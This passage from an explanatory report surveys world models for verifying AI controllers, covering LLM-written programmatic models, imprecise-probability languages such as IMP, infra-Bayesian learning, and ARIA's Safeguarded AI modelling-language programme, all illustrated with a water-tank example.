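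3. A numerical optimiser chooses the constants. It runs each program several steps ahead from recorded states, usually five, and minimises the sum of the squared errors. It first divides each variable's error by the typical size of that variable's change in one step, so that no variable dominates because of its units.
4. The system keeps the program with the lowest five-step error on recordings that it did not use for fitting.
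5. If necessary, the system revises this program in four rounds. In each round, the language model sees the program, its constants and a report of its errors, and proposes three revisions. The system fits them and keeps the best of the four programs, now judged over 25 steps. Rare situations, such as contact with an object's side, count as much as common ones.

Earlier systems asked the language model for the structure and the constants together, and then repaired a single program until it fitted. For the robot arm, these programs moved the fingertip directly, as if it were a free-floating point. No choice of constants can turn such a program into a jointed arm. By contrast, one of the six programs from the language model Qwen3.5 computed the fingertip's position from the two joint angles a and b:

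x = x₀ + l₁ cos(a) + l₂ cos(a + b)

y = y₀ + l₁ sin(a) + l₂ sin(a + b)

Qwen3.5 had guessed 1 metre for each link length, l₁ and l₂. The optimiser corrected both to within 3% of the true 12 centimetres.

But selection can only choose among the laws proposed. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed a jointed arm, and its best program did no better than one that predicts no change. It succeeded when Bai and Xiong had it write a general library of 24 mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before seeing any task.

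### Comparison with neural networks

Bai and Xiong fitted their programs to between 892 and 4,320 transitions per task. When the system worked only from camera images, planning with the revised programs succeeded in 87.6% of attempts on average, compared with 85.8% for LeWM, the best of three neural world models, and 96.2% for the true simulator. The programs did better than LeWM on the robot arm (100% against 86%) but worse on pushing a T-shaped block (75.6% against 96%).

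*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested how little data a programmatic model needs. The system learned two Atari games from demonstrations of less than a minute each and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its planner collected a key worth 100 points, although the player in the demonstration never scored. It also did so in a rearranged level for which it had no demonstration. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that uses a neural network but no world model, still had no points after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, however, PPO overtook the program after more than a million steps and finished far ahead. The program also relied on an object detector that the researchers adapted to each game by hand.

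The model's predictions were much less reliable outside the demonstration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it predicted 93% of the attributes of moving objects correctly in the demonstration, but only 76% in random frames. Its predictions were entirely correct in only 31% of those random frames, compared with 10% for a simpler system that writes a single program.

World models written as code work best when the world's rules can be stated exactly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Frasch, 2026) reports that checked programs stayed exact for 20 steps and on inputs far outside the usual range, while a trained neural network accumulated errors until its predictions collapsed. Frasch limits this result to worlds with symbolic states and leaves raw images to learned models.

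### What a good fit leaves unproved

Two of Bai and Xiong's runs on the robot arm produced the same law with nearly the same constants, but only one program limited how far the elbow could bend. The two programs had almost equal errors on held-out recordings, because the recorded arm rarely reached the limit. But the planner searches for useful actions, and without the limit it commanded angles that the arm can't reach. Adding the limit to the program that lacked it raised its success rate to that of the true simulator, and removing it from the other cut the rate to 82.8%. In a navigation task, only 21 of 892 transitions touched a wall, and the revised programs still let the agent pass through the wall.

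In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured this effect in a small chess-like game. Language models wrote the game as code from its rules and a sample of random games, and a program passed if it predicted every transition in the sample. The instructions omitted the rule that the player with more pieces wins if a game lasts 100 turns. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

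If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, a sample of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 0.025 and N = 40, that is about 36%. Nine of 20 programs passed, all with samples in which the rule never came up. A planner using these programs scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, where a fair match gives about 50%. The language models encoded the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one from examples, even when given more examples.

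The tank also has a rare rule, since an "off" command fails with probability 0.001. A record of 1,000 "off" commands has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no failures. A program in which the pump always turns off on command would then fit the record perfectly, and a verifier could correctly prove that the tank in this program never overflows, even though the real tank can.

A record without failures can still put an upper limit on the failure probability. If failures are independent and equally likely on each command, 2,065 commands without a failure give a limit of 0.00145 with 95% confidence, which is low enough for the certificate in the previous section. The world model should therefore contain this limit rather than zero, the value that best fits the record. However, the remaining 5% doubt is far larger than the 1 in 10,000 that the specification allows.

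### What a reviewer can see

Short programs seem to be readable by default. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can see that the two equations above describe a jointed arm. Bai and Xiong could also explain why the competing programs failed. None of the 17 that loaded used a trigonometric function. A missing line is harder to notice. A reviewer will overlook the absence of the elbow limit unless they already know that elbows have one.

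Accuracy can also make the code much longer. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the simpler system wrote fewer than 100 lines, and its mistakes were easy to see: the player could fly and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. The more accurate model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues has over 4,000 lines. It consists of many small programs, each with one law, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system multiplies their predictions together:

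p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ · p₂(next state)^θ₂ · …

It fits the weights θ to the data and deletes programs with low weights. Each law is easy to read, but a reviewer can't tell from the law alone what the whole model predicts. Suppose one program for the tank gives a 90% probability that the pump obeys an "off" command, and another gives a 90% probability that it fails when the relay is hot. With weights of 2 and 1, the combined model predicts that a pump with a hot relay obeys with probability

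0.9² · 0.1 / (0.9² · 0.1 + 0.1² · 0.9) = 0.9

The warning about hot relays is in the code, but it only cancels part of the other program's influence.

Requiring a tidier structure may not help either. *OPINE-World* (2026) compared several ways to organise programs written from the same observations. Code organised by type of object was longer and predicted less accurately than code that could link different types wherever they interacted.

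### Keeping many candidate programs

A system can keep several programs and assign each a probability instead of choosing one. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) gives this a formal basis by treating repeated samples from a language model as draws from a distribution over programs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the programs describe how another agent behaves. The system uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that better fit the agent's past actions, then keeps only the most likely ones.

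For the tank, suppose a language model proposes three programs, all equally likely at first, and the record contains 1,000 "off" commands without a failure. If nobody draws water during the next 60 readings, the results are:

| Program | Weight after the record | Probability of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| The pump always obeys | 58% | 0 |
| One command in 1,000 fails, for one minute | 21% | 3.3 in 100,000 |
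| One command in 1,000 fails, and the relay sticks for three minutes | 21% | 5.6 in 100 |

The most likely program makes the tank look perfectly safe, but the weighted average across all three programs is about 1.2 in 100, more than a hundred times the limit. Using only the most likely program would therefore miss the danger.

It also gives an auditor more to check. The record fits both kinds of failure equally well, so their relative weights come entirely from the starting probabilities. Those may reflect how often the language model happens to write such a program, and a program it never writes gets no weight. The tank would meet its specification only if the sticking relay's weight were below about 0.2%, and somebody would have to justify that number. The auditor can skip unlikely programs only if their combined weight is below 1 in 10,000, because all of them might make an overflow certain.

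Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing a distribution over candidate programs by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that people have already built, such as those in the scientific literature. This could expose a missing mechanism without anyone reading every program. Another option is to require the system to meet the specification under every candidate program. The weights then don't matter, but one far-fetched program can cause a safe system to be rejected.

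### A restricted language checked by a solver

A smaller language makes some errors easier for a machine to catch. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, used one to create tests of whether AI agents follow written procedures when they use software tools. A language model reads part of a manual and writes a world model of the tools. The model declares typed variables and gives each tool preconditions, which must hold before an agent uses it, and postconditions, which describe the result. Variables that the postconditions don't mention stay the same. The tank's "off" command might look like this:

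```
(model
  (var level Int)
  (transition command_off
    (params)
    (pre  (>= level 88))
    (post (>= (next level) (- level 3))
          (<= (next level) (+ level 4)))))
```

If draws are in whole litres, the two postconditions cover both a pump that responds to commands and one that fails. A validator rejects conditions with type errors, and a fixed procedure translates the model into formulas for the solver Z3.

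The language model separately writes a list of checks that an agent's tool calls must pass. Z3 then looks for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but violates a precondition in the world model. In an example about buying office hardware, the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't specify the order. Z3 found a sequence that assigned the worker first, so the language model added a requirement that the inventory lookup come first. Another search looks for checks that are too strict. The language model can make repairs only through a fixed set of typed edits, which keeps the result well formed.

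GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, generated 703 test cases from six manuals, and 297 passed this process within five rounds of repair. Anand and colleagues read all 297 and removed 12, mostly for technical faults such as requiring an exact wording. They found no case in which the world model and the checks contained the same invented rule. That is encouraging, but the same language model wrote both from the same text, so an ambiguous sentence could lead to the same error in both. Anand and colleagues do not claim to certify that the tests match the manual, and the process can miss errors that take more than 16 calls to appear.

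Like KeYmaera X's basic language, this one has no probabilities, so Z3 could show that the tank can overflow but not how unlikely that is.

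## Uncertainty without known probabilities in the language IMP

IMP is a probabilistic programming language with two kinds of coin, one with a known probability of heads and one with an unknown probability. An IMP program therefore represents a set of probability distributions, and a query returns a range instead of a single number. In the ordinary probabilistic program for the tank, the modeller had to invent probabilities for the demand. In IMP, the modeller can leave them unspecified and still state that an "off" command fails with probability 0.001.

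### Ellsberg's urn and credal sets

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No single probability distribution justifies both preferences. If r, g and b are the probabilities of drawing each colour, the first preference requires r > g, while the second requires g + b > r + b, and therefore g > r.

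A credal set avoids the contradiction. For the urn, it contains every distribution of the form

P(red) = 1/3, P(green) = g, P(blue) = 2/3 − g, with 0 ≤ g ≤ 2/3.

The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. It is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, so every event has a largest and a smallest probability, called its upper and lower probabilities. For green these are 2/3 and 0, and for red both are 1/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lower probability prefers betting on red (1/3) to green (0), and on "green or blue" (2/3) to "red or blue" (1/3), which matches the common preferences.

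The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns that such ranges omit information in the set. The probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3, but the ranges don't show that the two probabilities always sum to exactly 2/3. The entry also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who suggest that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage. If so, the urn is weaker evidence of how people hold beliefs. This matters less for a verifier, because the credal set already covers the case where an opponent fills the urn.

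### Two programs that should differ

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, study a very small language with a fair coin and an instruction called `knight`. Each `knight` draws "true" or "false" from a new urn with unknown contents. They compare two programs:

```
shared:
  x <- knight; z <- coin;
  if z then (if x then red else green)
       else (if x then red else blue)

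separate:
  x <- knight; y <- knight; z <- coin;
  if z then (if x then red else green)
       else (if y then red else blue)
```

In `shared`, the result is red if x is true, and green or blue with equal probability if x is false. The credal set consists of all mixtures of these two cases, so green and blue are always equally likely. In `separate`, x can be true while y is false, which gives red or blue with equal probability.

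In both programs, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 1/2. But a bet that wins $10 on green and loses $10 on blue has an expected value of exactly zero in `shared` and anywhere from −$5 to $5 in `separate`.

Liell-Cock and Staton want the language to obey some ordinary laws. The order of two draws shouldn't matter if neither uses the other's result, and a programmer should be able to add or delete a draw that nothing uses. If both branches of an `if` begin with the same instruction, it should be possible to move that instruction in front of the `if`, and back again. Together, these laws prove that the two programs are equal:

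```
1  x <- knight; z <- coin;
   if z then (if x then red else green) else (if x then red else blue)

2  z <- coin; x <- knight;
   if z then (if x then red else green) else (if x then red else blue)

3  z <- coin;
   if z then (x <- knight; if x then red else green)
        else (x <- knight; if x then red else blue)

4  z <- coin;
   if z then (x <- knight; if x then red else green)
        else (y <- knight; if y then red else blue)

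5  z <- coin;
   if z then (x <- knight; y <- knight; if x then red else green)
        else (x <- knight; y <- knight; if y then red else blue)

6  z <- coin; x <- knight; y <- knight;
   if z then (if x then red else green) else (if y then red else blue)

7  x <- knight; y <- knight; z <- coin;
   if z then (if x then red else green) else (if y then red else blue)
```

Line 2 swaps the coin and the unknown draw. Line 3 moves the unknown draw into both branches. Line 4 renames a variable in one branch, which never changes what a program does. Line 5 adds an unused draw to each branch, line 6 moves both draws back in front of the `if`, and line 7 moves the coin to the end. Line 1 is `shared` and line 7 is `separate`.

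A compiler might make any of these changes to tidy up a program. The problem starts at line 3, where `knight` appears twice and the notation doesn't show whether the two branches use the same urn.

The problem would get worse if we added another plausible law, that swapping the two outcomes of an unknown choice makes no difference, as is true of a fair coin. The laws would then imply that every unknown choice is a fair coin, with a probability of 50% for each outcome.

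### Why convex sets depend on the order

The standard way to give such programs a meaning is the convex powerset monad. A monad is, roughly, a rule for running one program and passing its result to the next. In this monad, each program stands for a convex set of distributions. To combine two programs in sequence, one picks a distribution from the second program's set for each possible result of the first, then averages these distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the results. The combined program stands for the set of all distributions obtainable this way.

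This rule gives different answers for lines 1 and 2. If the coin comes first, the unknown draw can be red after heads and blue after tails, which gives red or blue with equal probability. If the draw comes first, x is already fixed when the coin lands, so this mixture is impossible. Moving the coin before the draw therefore enlarges the set from that of `shared` to that of `separate`. The order of independent steps can matter, which means the construction is not commutative.

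An adversary who chooses the unknowns can, in effect, choose them after seeing the result of the coin flip. PRISM's policies also allow this, because the demand in one minute may depend on earlier pump faults. noDice, a recent extension of Dice, also has an unnamed open choice, and Liell-Cock and Staton note that reordering can change the meaning of its programs too.

### Naming each unknown choice

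The remedy is to name each unknown choice. With `knight(a1)` in both branches, line 3 still means `shared` after the variable is renamed. With `knight(a1)` in one branch and `knight(a2)` in the other, it means `separate`. The faulty proof no longer works because no law permits changing `a1` into `a2`.

A program now stands for a table with one ordinary distribution for each setting of its names. For `separate`, the table is:

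| a1 | a2 | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| false | true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| false | false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The table for `shared` has only one name and keeps the top and bottom rows. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of the rows. When someone joins two programs, they keep the two sets of names separate, so that unrelated unknowns don't become linked by accident.

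Liell-Cock and Staton state their laws using Markov categories, an abstract theory of processes that may be random. One can draw these processes as boxes connected by wires. Wires can be copied or cut off, and the order of boxes that don't feed into one another doesn't matter. In finite probability, for example, each box is a matrix whose columns are distributions, and connecting two boxes means multiplying their matrices. Copying the result of one coin toss differs from tossing twice, and the theory uses this difference to define which boxes are deterministic. Markov categories that also support if-then-else obey exactly the laws above. The named version labels each box with the unknowns it uses.

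One of the two main theorems is that names give tighter bounds. Joining two named programs and then computing the credal set always gives a result that lies inside the set obtained by computing the two credal sets first and then joining them. This is because joining the sets lets the unknown take a different value after each intermediate result, while a name keeps it the same. Because of this containment, a bound from the cruder method of joining sets is still valid, though it may be too high.

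The other theorem, called maximality, shows that the names are necessary. For example, a program that returns the value of a1 and one that returns its opposite both return "true" with a completely unknown probability, so their credal sets are identical. Suppose each is placed in a larger program that tosses a fair coin, returns the original program's answer on heads and the value of a1 on tails, and labels the answer with the side of the coin. The heads and tails answers match for the first program and differ for the second, so the larger programs have different credal sets. In general, treating any two programs with different tables as equal would either equate different credal sets or break the laws for combining programs.

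### The robot and three ways to compute

IMP puts this theory into practice in a library of about 1,200 lines for the programming language Haskell. Ellsberg's urn takes three lines:

```
isRed   <- flip (1/3)
isGreen <- knight "split"
return (if isRed then Red else if isGreen then Green else Blue)
```

The names appear in the program's type, and the Haskell compiler rejects a program that joins two parts that use the same name. IMP translates programs into decision diagrams, as Dice does. An unknown coin becomes an ordinary variable in the diagram, except that its probability is left unspecified until someone makes a query.

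IMP can also represent interval-valued Markov decision processes, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain limits. In one example, a robot has to make two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP writes each move as an unknown choice between a coin with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.9. The extreme cases are:

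| Chance that each move succeeds | At goal | Halfway | Still at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for both moves | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for one and 0.9 for the other, in either order | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 for both moves | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The robot therefore reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

IMP has three methods for finding such ranges. Exact enumeration tries every extreme setting of the names and takes the smallest and largest results. It gives the true range, but it must try 2ᵏ settings for k names. Computing tight ranges is provably hard in general, so no method is likely to avoid exponential running time in every case.

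Gradient descent starts with all the unknowns at 50% and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes the result worse. This is much faster, but the search can stop at a point that isn't the worst case. An upper probability found this way may be too low, so it can't support a safety guarantee. On versions of Ellsberg's urn with more colours, the method stayed accurate only up to nine colours.

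Interval arithmetic replaces each unknown probability with the range from 0 to 1 and goes through the diagram once. Its bounds are sound but can be loose, because the calculation does not enforce that the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to 1. It can also treat the same name differently in different places. For the bet on green against blue in `shared`, it gives −5 to 5 instead of zero. Enumeration and interval arithmetic are the two methods to use for guarantees, but both use floating-point numbers, so a strict certificate would also have to account for rounding.

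### The tank with one name or sixty

Let `choose` be an unknown choice among several values, which IMP can build from yes-or-no choices. The modeller can put the tank's demand before the loop or inside it:

```
one name:
  draw <- choose "demand" [0,1,2,3]
  repeat 60 times: run one minute with this draw

one name per minute:
  for t = 1 to 60:
    draw <- choose ("demand" + t) [0,1,2,3]
    run one minute with this draw
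```

With one name, people draw the same unknown amount every minute, while with sixty names the unknown amount can differ from minute to minute. The upper probability of overflow is 3.3 in 100,000 in both programs, because overflow is most likely when people draw nothing, and both programs allow that.

The choice does affect the stricter requirement from the section on PRISM, which allows a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 that the AI's tank overflows and the idle one does not. With one name and shared pump faults, the controller passes because the upper probability is below 1 in a billion. If nobody draws water, the two tanks behave identically, and if people draw a litre or more every minute, the AI's tank almost never overflows. With a name for each of the sixty minutes, people can again draw a lot at first and nothing afterwards, so the upper probability returns to about 3 in 100,000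 and the controller fails. An auditor can see in the code how many names are used, but has to know that real households don't draw water at a constant rate to judge which version is right.

Even sixty names fix every draw before any fault occurs, so they exclude a household that hears the pump running and turns off the taps. To include such reactions, the modeller would need different names after different histories, as in `separate`. Excluding them doesn't affect the tank's original specification, since the bound holds for every pattern of demand. For other systems, a tighter bound from fewer names depends on the assumption that the people involved don't react.

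Sixty names are also too many for enumeration, because they allow 4⁶⁰ patterns of demand. Interval arithmetic would give a useless bound far above 1, because at each open choice it adds the upper values of the branches instead of taking the largest. PRISM's calculation takes the largest value at every reading, which lets demand depend on faults. By the theorem on tighter bounds, its result is also a valid upper bound for the program with sixty names.

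IMP can also express a pump whose failure probability lies somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.0015, which KeYmaera X's logic cannot. If nobody draws water, the probability of overflow ranges from about 0.4 to 10.8 in 100,000, so the tank fails its specification.

### Evidence that widens the range or leaves it unchanged

Critics of imprecise probability point out that evidence can make a range wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose the pump has a warning lamp, but nobody knows which way round an electrician wired it. It lights up either when an "off" command fails or when the command works. In IMP:

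```
fault    <- flip 0.001
reversed <- knight "wiring"
observe (lamp is on)
return fault
```

Before anyone looks at the lamp, the probability of a fault is exactly 0.001. IMP handles `observe` by applying Bayes' rule separately to each setting of the names. If the lamp is lit, a fault is certain under normal wiring and impossible under reversed wiring, so the probability now ranges from 0 to 1. An unlit lamp gives the same range.

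This looks less strange given the whole credal set. The lamp reading links the fault to the wiring, and the range for the fault alone leaves out that link. If an engineer then checks the wiring, it becomes certain whether there is a fault. Dilation is still a practical problem for a controller that recalculates after every reading and acts on the worst case. It would shut off the water as soon as it read the lamp, although it could have decided beforehand to ignore the lamp and accept a risk of 0.001.

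Evidence can also fail to narrow a range. Suppose the pump's failure probability is fixed at an unknown value between 0.0005 and 0.0015. Updating each setting separately leaves both extremes in place, so after a million successful commands the range for the next one is still 0.0005 to 0.0015. Lyon (2017) calls this the inductive learning problem and considers it under the assumption that credal sets represent vague beliefs. One response is to assign ordinary probabilities to the possible rates when there are good grounds to do so, and to leave open only what the records can't settle. The modeller must then defend those probabilities. Liell-Cock and Staton list statistical inference in such languages as an open question.

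Leaving a probability unspecified doesn't always produce a wide range of results, however. In the Monty Hall game, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another one that hides a goat. If the contestant has picked the car, the host can open either remaining door, with unknown probabilities. An IMP model can leave those probabilities unspecified and still give exactly 2/3 as the probability of winning by switching doors.

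### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that uses sets closely related to credal sets. Vanessa Kosoy originated most of the ideas and developed them with Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. But the world contains the learner itself and much that is more complex than the learner, so no hypothesis simple enough to compute can describe all of it.

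An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "every other bit is 0", and represents all the probability distributions that fit it. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these distributions. It can also assign ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses and update them on evidence.

Sets of distributions are not enough for this, because updating them can make an agent abandon a good plan. In one example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probabilities for them. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads, it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

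Saying "tails" is clearly best when the coin lands tails. For heads, the agent can compare its options before the toss:

| Reply to heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails". But if the agent sees heads and discards the other branch, each reply yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

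The solution is to remember the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Infra-Bayesianism therefore replaces each distribution μ with a pair that values a reward function f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b

where λ is the weight of the branch that the agent is in, and b is the expected reward from branches that observation has ruled out. With λ = 0.5 in this example, the calculation after the toss gives the same figures as the table. The same bookkeeping would let the tank's controller keep to a plan to ignore the lamp.

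Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study learning with ordinary credal sets. Each model assigns a credal set to every action. The outcome in each round may follow any distribution in the chosen action's set, and which one it follows may depend on what the agent did earlier. Regret here is how far the agent's total reward falls short of what the best action would guarantee under a true model. For a task with S states and A actions, repeated for T episodes of H steps, they prove that regret grows at most in proportion to H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

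This also partly answers the objection that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic, because several models can be true at once. If people always draw at least 1 litre, then "0 to 3 litres" and "1 to 3 litres" are both true, and a learner with low regret on both will eventually do about as well as the more favourable model guarantees. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one with a similar bound exists.

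Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for problems whose state doesn't change. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the more rewarding arm also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probabilities for whether the world was safe or risky.

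When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct probabilities did equally well, but one that assumed only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this. A developer would have to decide whether protection against a wrong prior justifies the additional regret.

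### Disputed decision rules

*Learning Probabilities* (2019) lists several alternatives from economics to judging options by their worst case under a credal set. One is the smooth ambiguity model, which assigns second-order probabilities to the distributions and so reintroduces, in another form, the numbers that the credal set was meant to avoid.

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no promising rule for imprecise probabilities handles sequences of choices properly. Suppose someone has no idea how likely rain is and is offered two bets in a row. One loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both earns $5 for certain. But each bet on its own could lose $10, so someone who judges them separately by the worst case will refuse both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga's argument does not establish its conclusion.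 Applying the worst-case rule to the whole plan favours taking both bets, but this only works if the person knows about the second bet when offered the first.

This dispute mostly doesn't affect a verifier, because the verifier only has to compare the upper probability of harm with a limit, and the controller's whole policy is fixed in advance. It matters more for an AI system that uses the credal set to choose its own actions, since the system may face choices that its designers didn't include in the plan.

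## ARIA's attempt at one shared modelling language

Each language described so far leaves out something that a full model of the tank needs. PRISM requires finitely many states, KeYmaera X's basic logic has no probabilities, and IMP has no differential equations. In April 2024, ARIA invited researchers to help define a language without these gaps, as the first step of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme at the time. ARIA now wants a common foundation that can host many languages, rather than a single language.

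### Why ARIA wanted a new language

Every other part of the programme depended on the language. Dalrymple (2024) explained in *Programme Discussion Report* that one group would implement it, another would build an interface for it, a third would train AI systems to use it, and a fourth would apply it to real problems. He thought the existing languages for digital twins, which are computer models of particular machines or buildings, were inadequate. Languages such as Modelica and DTDL couldn't keep track of model versions or express probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural controllers.

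ARIA's call for proposals adds that mathematical modelling has split into groups that don't know each other's concepts. A water company might use differential equations for the flow in its pipes, a Markov chain for wear in its pumps and a Petri net for its repair crews. Even if each model is good, the company has no language in which to state or prove a claim about all three together.

ARIA hoped to repeat the success of the relational database. In 1970, Edgar Codd proposed storing data as tables and answering questions with a few operations, such as selecting rows or joining two tables. Each operation produces another table, so users can combine operations freely, and they don't need to know how the computer stores the data. The query language SQL grew out of this idea. ARIA wanted something similar for uncertain knowledge about changing systems, with a few operations that combine models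 and produce another model. This is harder than Codd's problem because his tables are all the same kind of object, while a differential equation and a Markov chain may not even treat time the same way.

The most ambitious goal was a single composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A network of AI systems would use it to keep one another and all other AI systems within agreed risk limits.

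### What the language had to do

ARIA didn't expect any team to meet all its requirements, or even to know all the concepts in them. In outline, they were:

| Group | What ARIA asked for |
|---|---|
| Kinds of model | Many or all of: Petri nets, differential equations with and without noise, Markov processes, games with several players, hybrid systems, Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs |
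| Kinds of uncertainty | Known probabilities, open choices, and partiality, where a model gives no result in some cases |
| Ways of composing | Switching between modes, running systems side by side that must agree where they meet, and letting one system's behaviour set another's parameters |
| Relations between models | Exact simulation, sound abstraction, and approximation within a proven distance |
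| Certificates | At least two kinds, with room for more; examples include solver output, proofs by induction and neural supermartingales |
| Neural networks | Networks with 100 million parameters, kept open to inspection |
| Version control | Small changes to a part should need only small changes to the whole model and its certificates |

ARIA called credal sets an elegant starting point for combining chance with open choices. ARIA also considered it critical that people could compose different kinds of models.

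The certificates had to cover claims that begin with "for every" and then compare probabilities at different times, with several comparisons joined by "and" and "or". This form allows some claims that PCTL can't express. For example, it could limit the AI controller's extra risk in the tank as follows:

For every fixed pattern of demand, P(AI's tank has overflowed by minute 60) ≤ P(idle tank has overflowed by minute 60) + 0.00001

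Unlike the doubled PRISM model, the inequality above needs no assumption about whether the tanks share pump faults, because it uses each tank's probability separately. The controller still fails under the same demand as before, with heavy use in the first minute and none afterwards.

The 100-million-parameter neural networks in ARIA's requirement are thousands of times larger than the certificates described earlier, which used two or three hidden layers of 128 units. Many such networks are piecewise affine, which means that their inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. A verifier can use this structure, so ARIA wanted the language to expose it. ARIA also wanted the language to represent controllers that combine several networks or search through a tree of possible actions.

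Version control may be the hardest requirement to meet in general, because a small change to a model can invalidate the whole argument for its safety. Suppose engineers replace the tank's pump with one that adds 5 litres a minute instead of 4. Only one number in the model changes, but normal operation can now bring the level to almost 93 litres, and from there two failures cause an overflow instead of three. The worst-case probability rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, 16 times the limit. No language would let the engineers repair the certificate with a small edit, because its claim is now false, but a good one could at least show them which step of the proof failed.

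### Short descriptions and slow computations

ARIA wrote that it was "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". This means a model should be short to write down, even if a computer would take a very long time to work through its behaviour. For example, ten different tanks that feed one another have about 10¹³ joint states, but describing them takes only ten short descriptions and a list of the pipes. A table of those states would be easy to process row by row, but it would be too long for a person to audit.

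This preference makes sense if nobody has to run the model. In a July 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said people often mistake this kind of world model for a simulator. It can't predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He expects the assumptions to be short because successful scientific theories have been short. The proofs could be too complicated for any person to follow, as long as a machine can check them.

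His example is the Navier–Stokes equation for the motion of fluids, which is short but very hard to solve. If a neural network proposes a solution, a checker can substitute it into the equation and measure how much the two sides differ, which is much easier than finding the solution. However, in a turbulent flow a small difference can grow quickly, so a proof would also need to bound how far the proposed solution can drift from the true one.

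Even if a model has a short description, finding a proof about it therefore still takes computation, and some short models may have no short proofs. ARIA was relying on AI systems to search for the proofs.

### The 22 theory projects

ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory work and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It funded 22 projects, which would average about £160,000 each if it kept to that budget. It estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026.

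The grouping below is inferred from ARIA's project descriptions, and several projects fit more than one row. ARIA lists 15 projects as active and 7 as closed.

| Part of the language | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and their connections | Myers (composing systems); Calinescu (ULTIMATE); Hadzihasanovic (Petri nets with several modes); Kavvos (event structures) | Yoshida (communication protocols) |
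| Chance and ignorance | Staton (imprecise probability) | Kammar (quasi-Borel spaces); Kosoy (infra-Bayesian learning); Zanasi (diagrams for random processes) |
| Specifications | Capucci (logics for systems); Komendantskaya and Atkey (logic for machine learning); Sobocinski (diagrams as logic); Rajani and Orchard (types that track quantities) | Silva (logic for randomised distributed programs) |
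| Abstraction and distance | Rosas (choosing the level of detail); Bonchi (distances between behaviours) | None |
| Certificates and neural networks | Abate (certifying AI agents); Giacobbe (supermartingales) | Gogioso (algorithms for analysing networks) |
| Shared mathematics | Gambino (profunctors); Corfield (philosophy and category theory) | Master and Mihejevs (programming with categories) |

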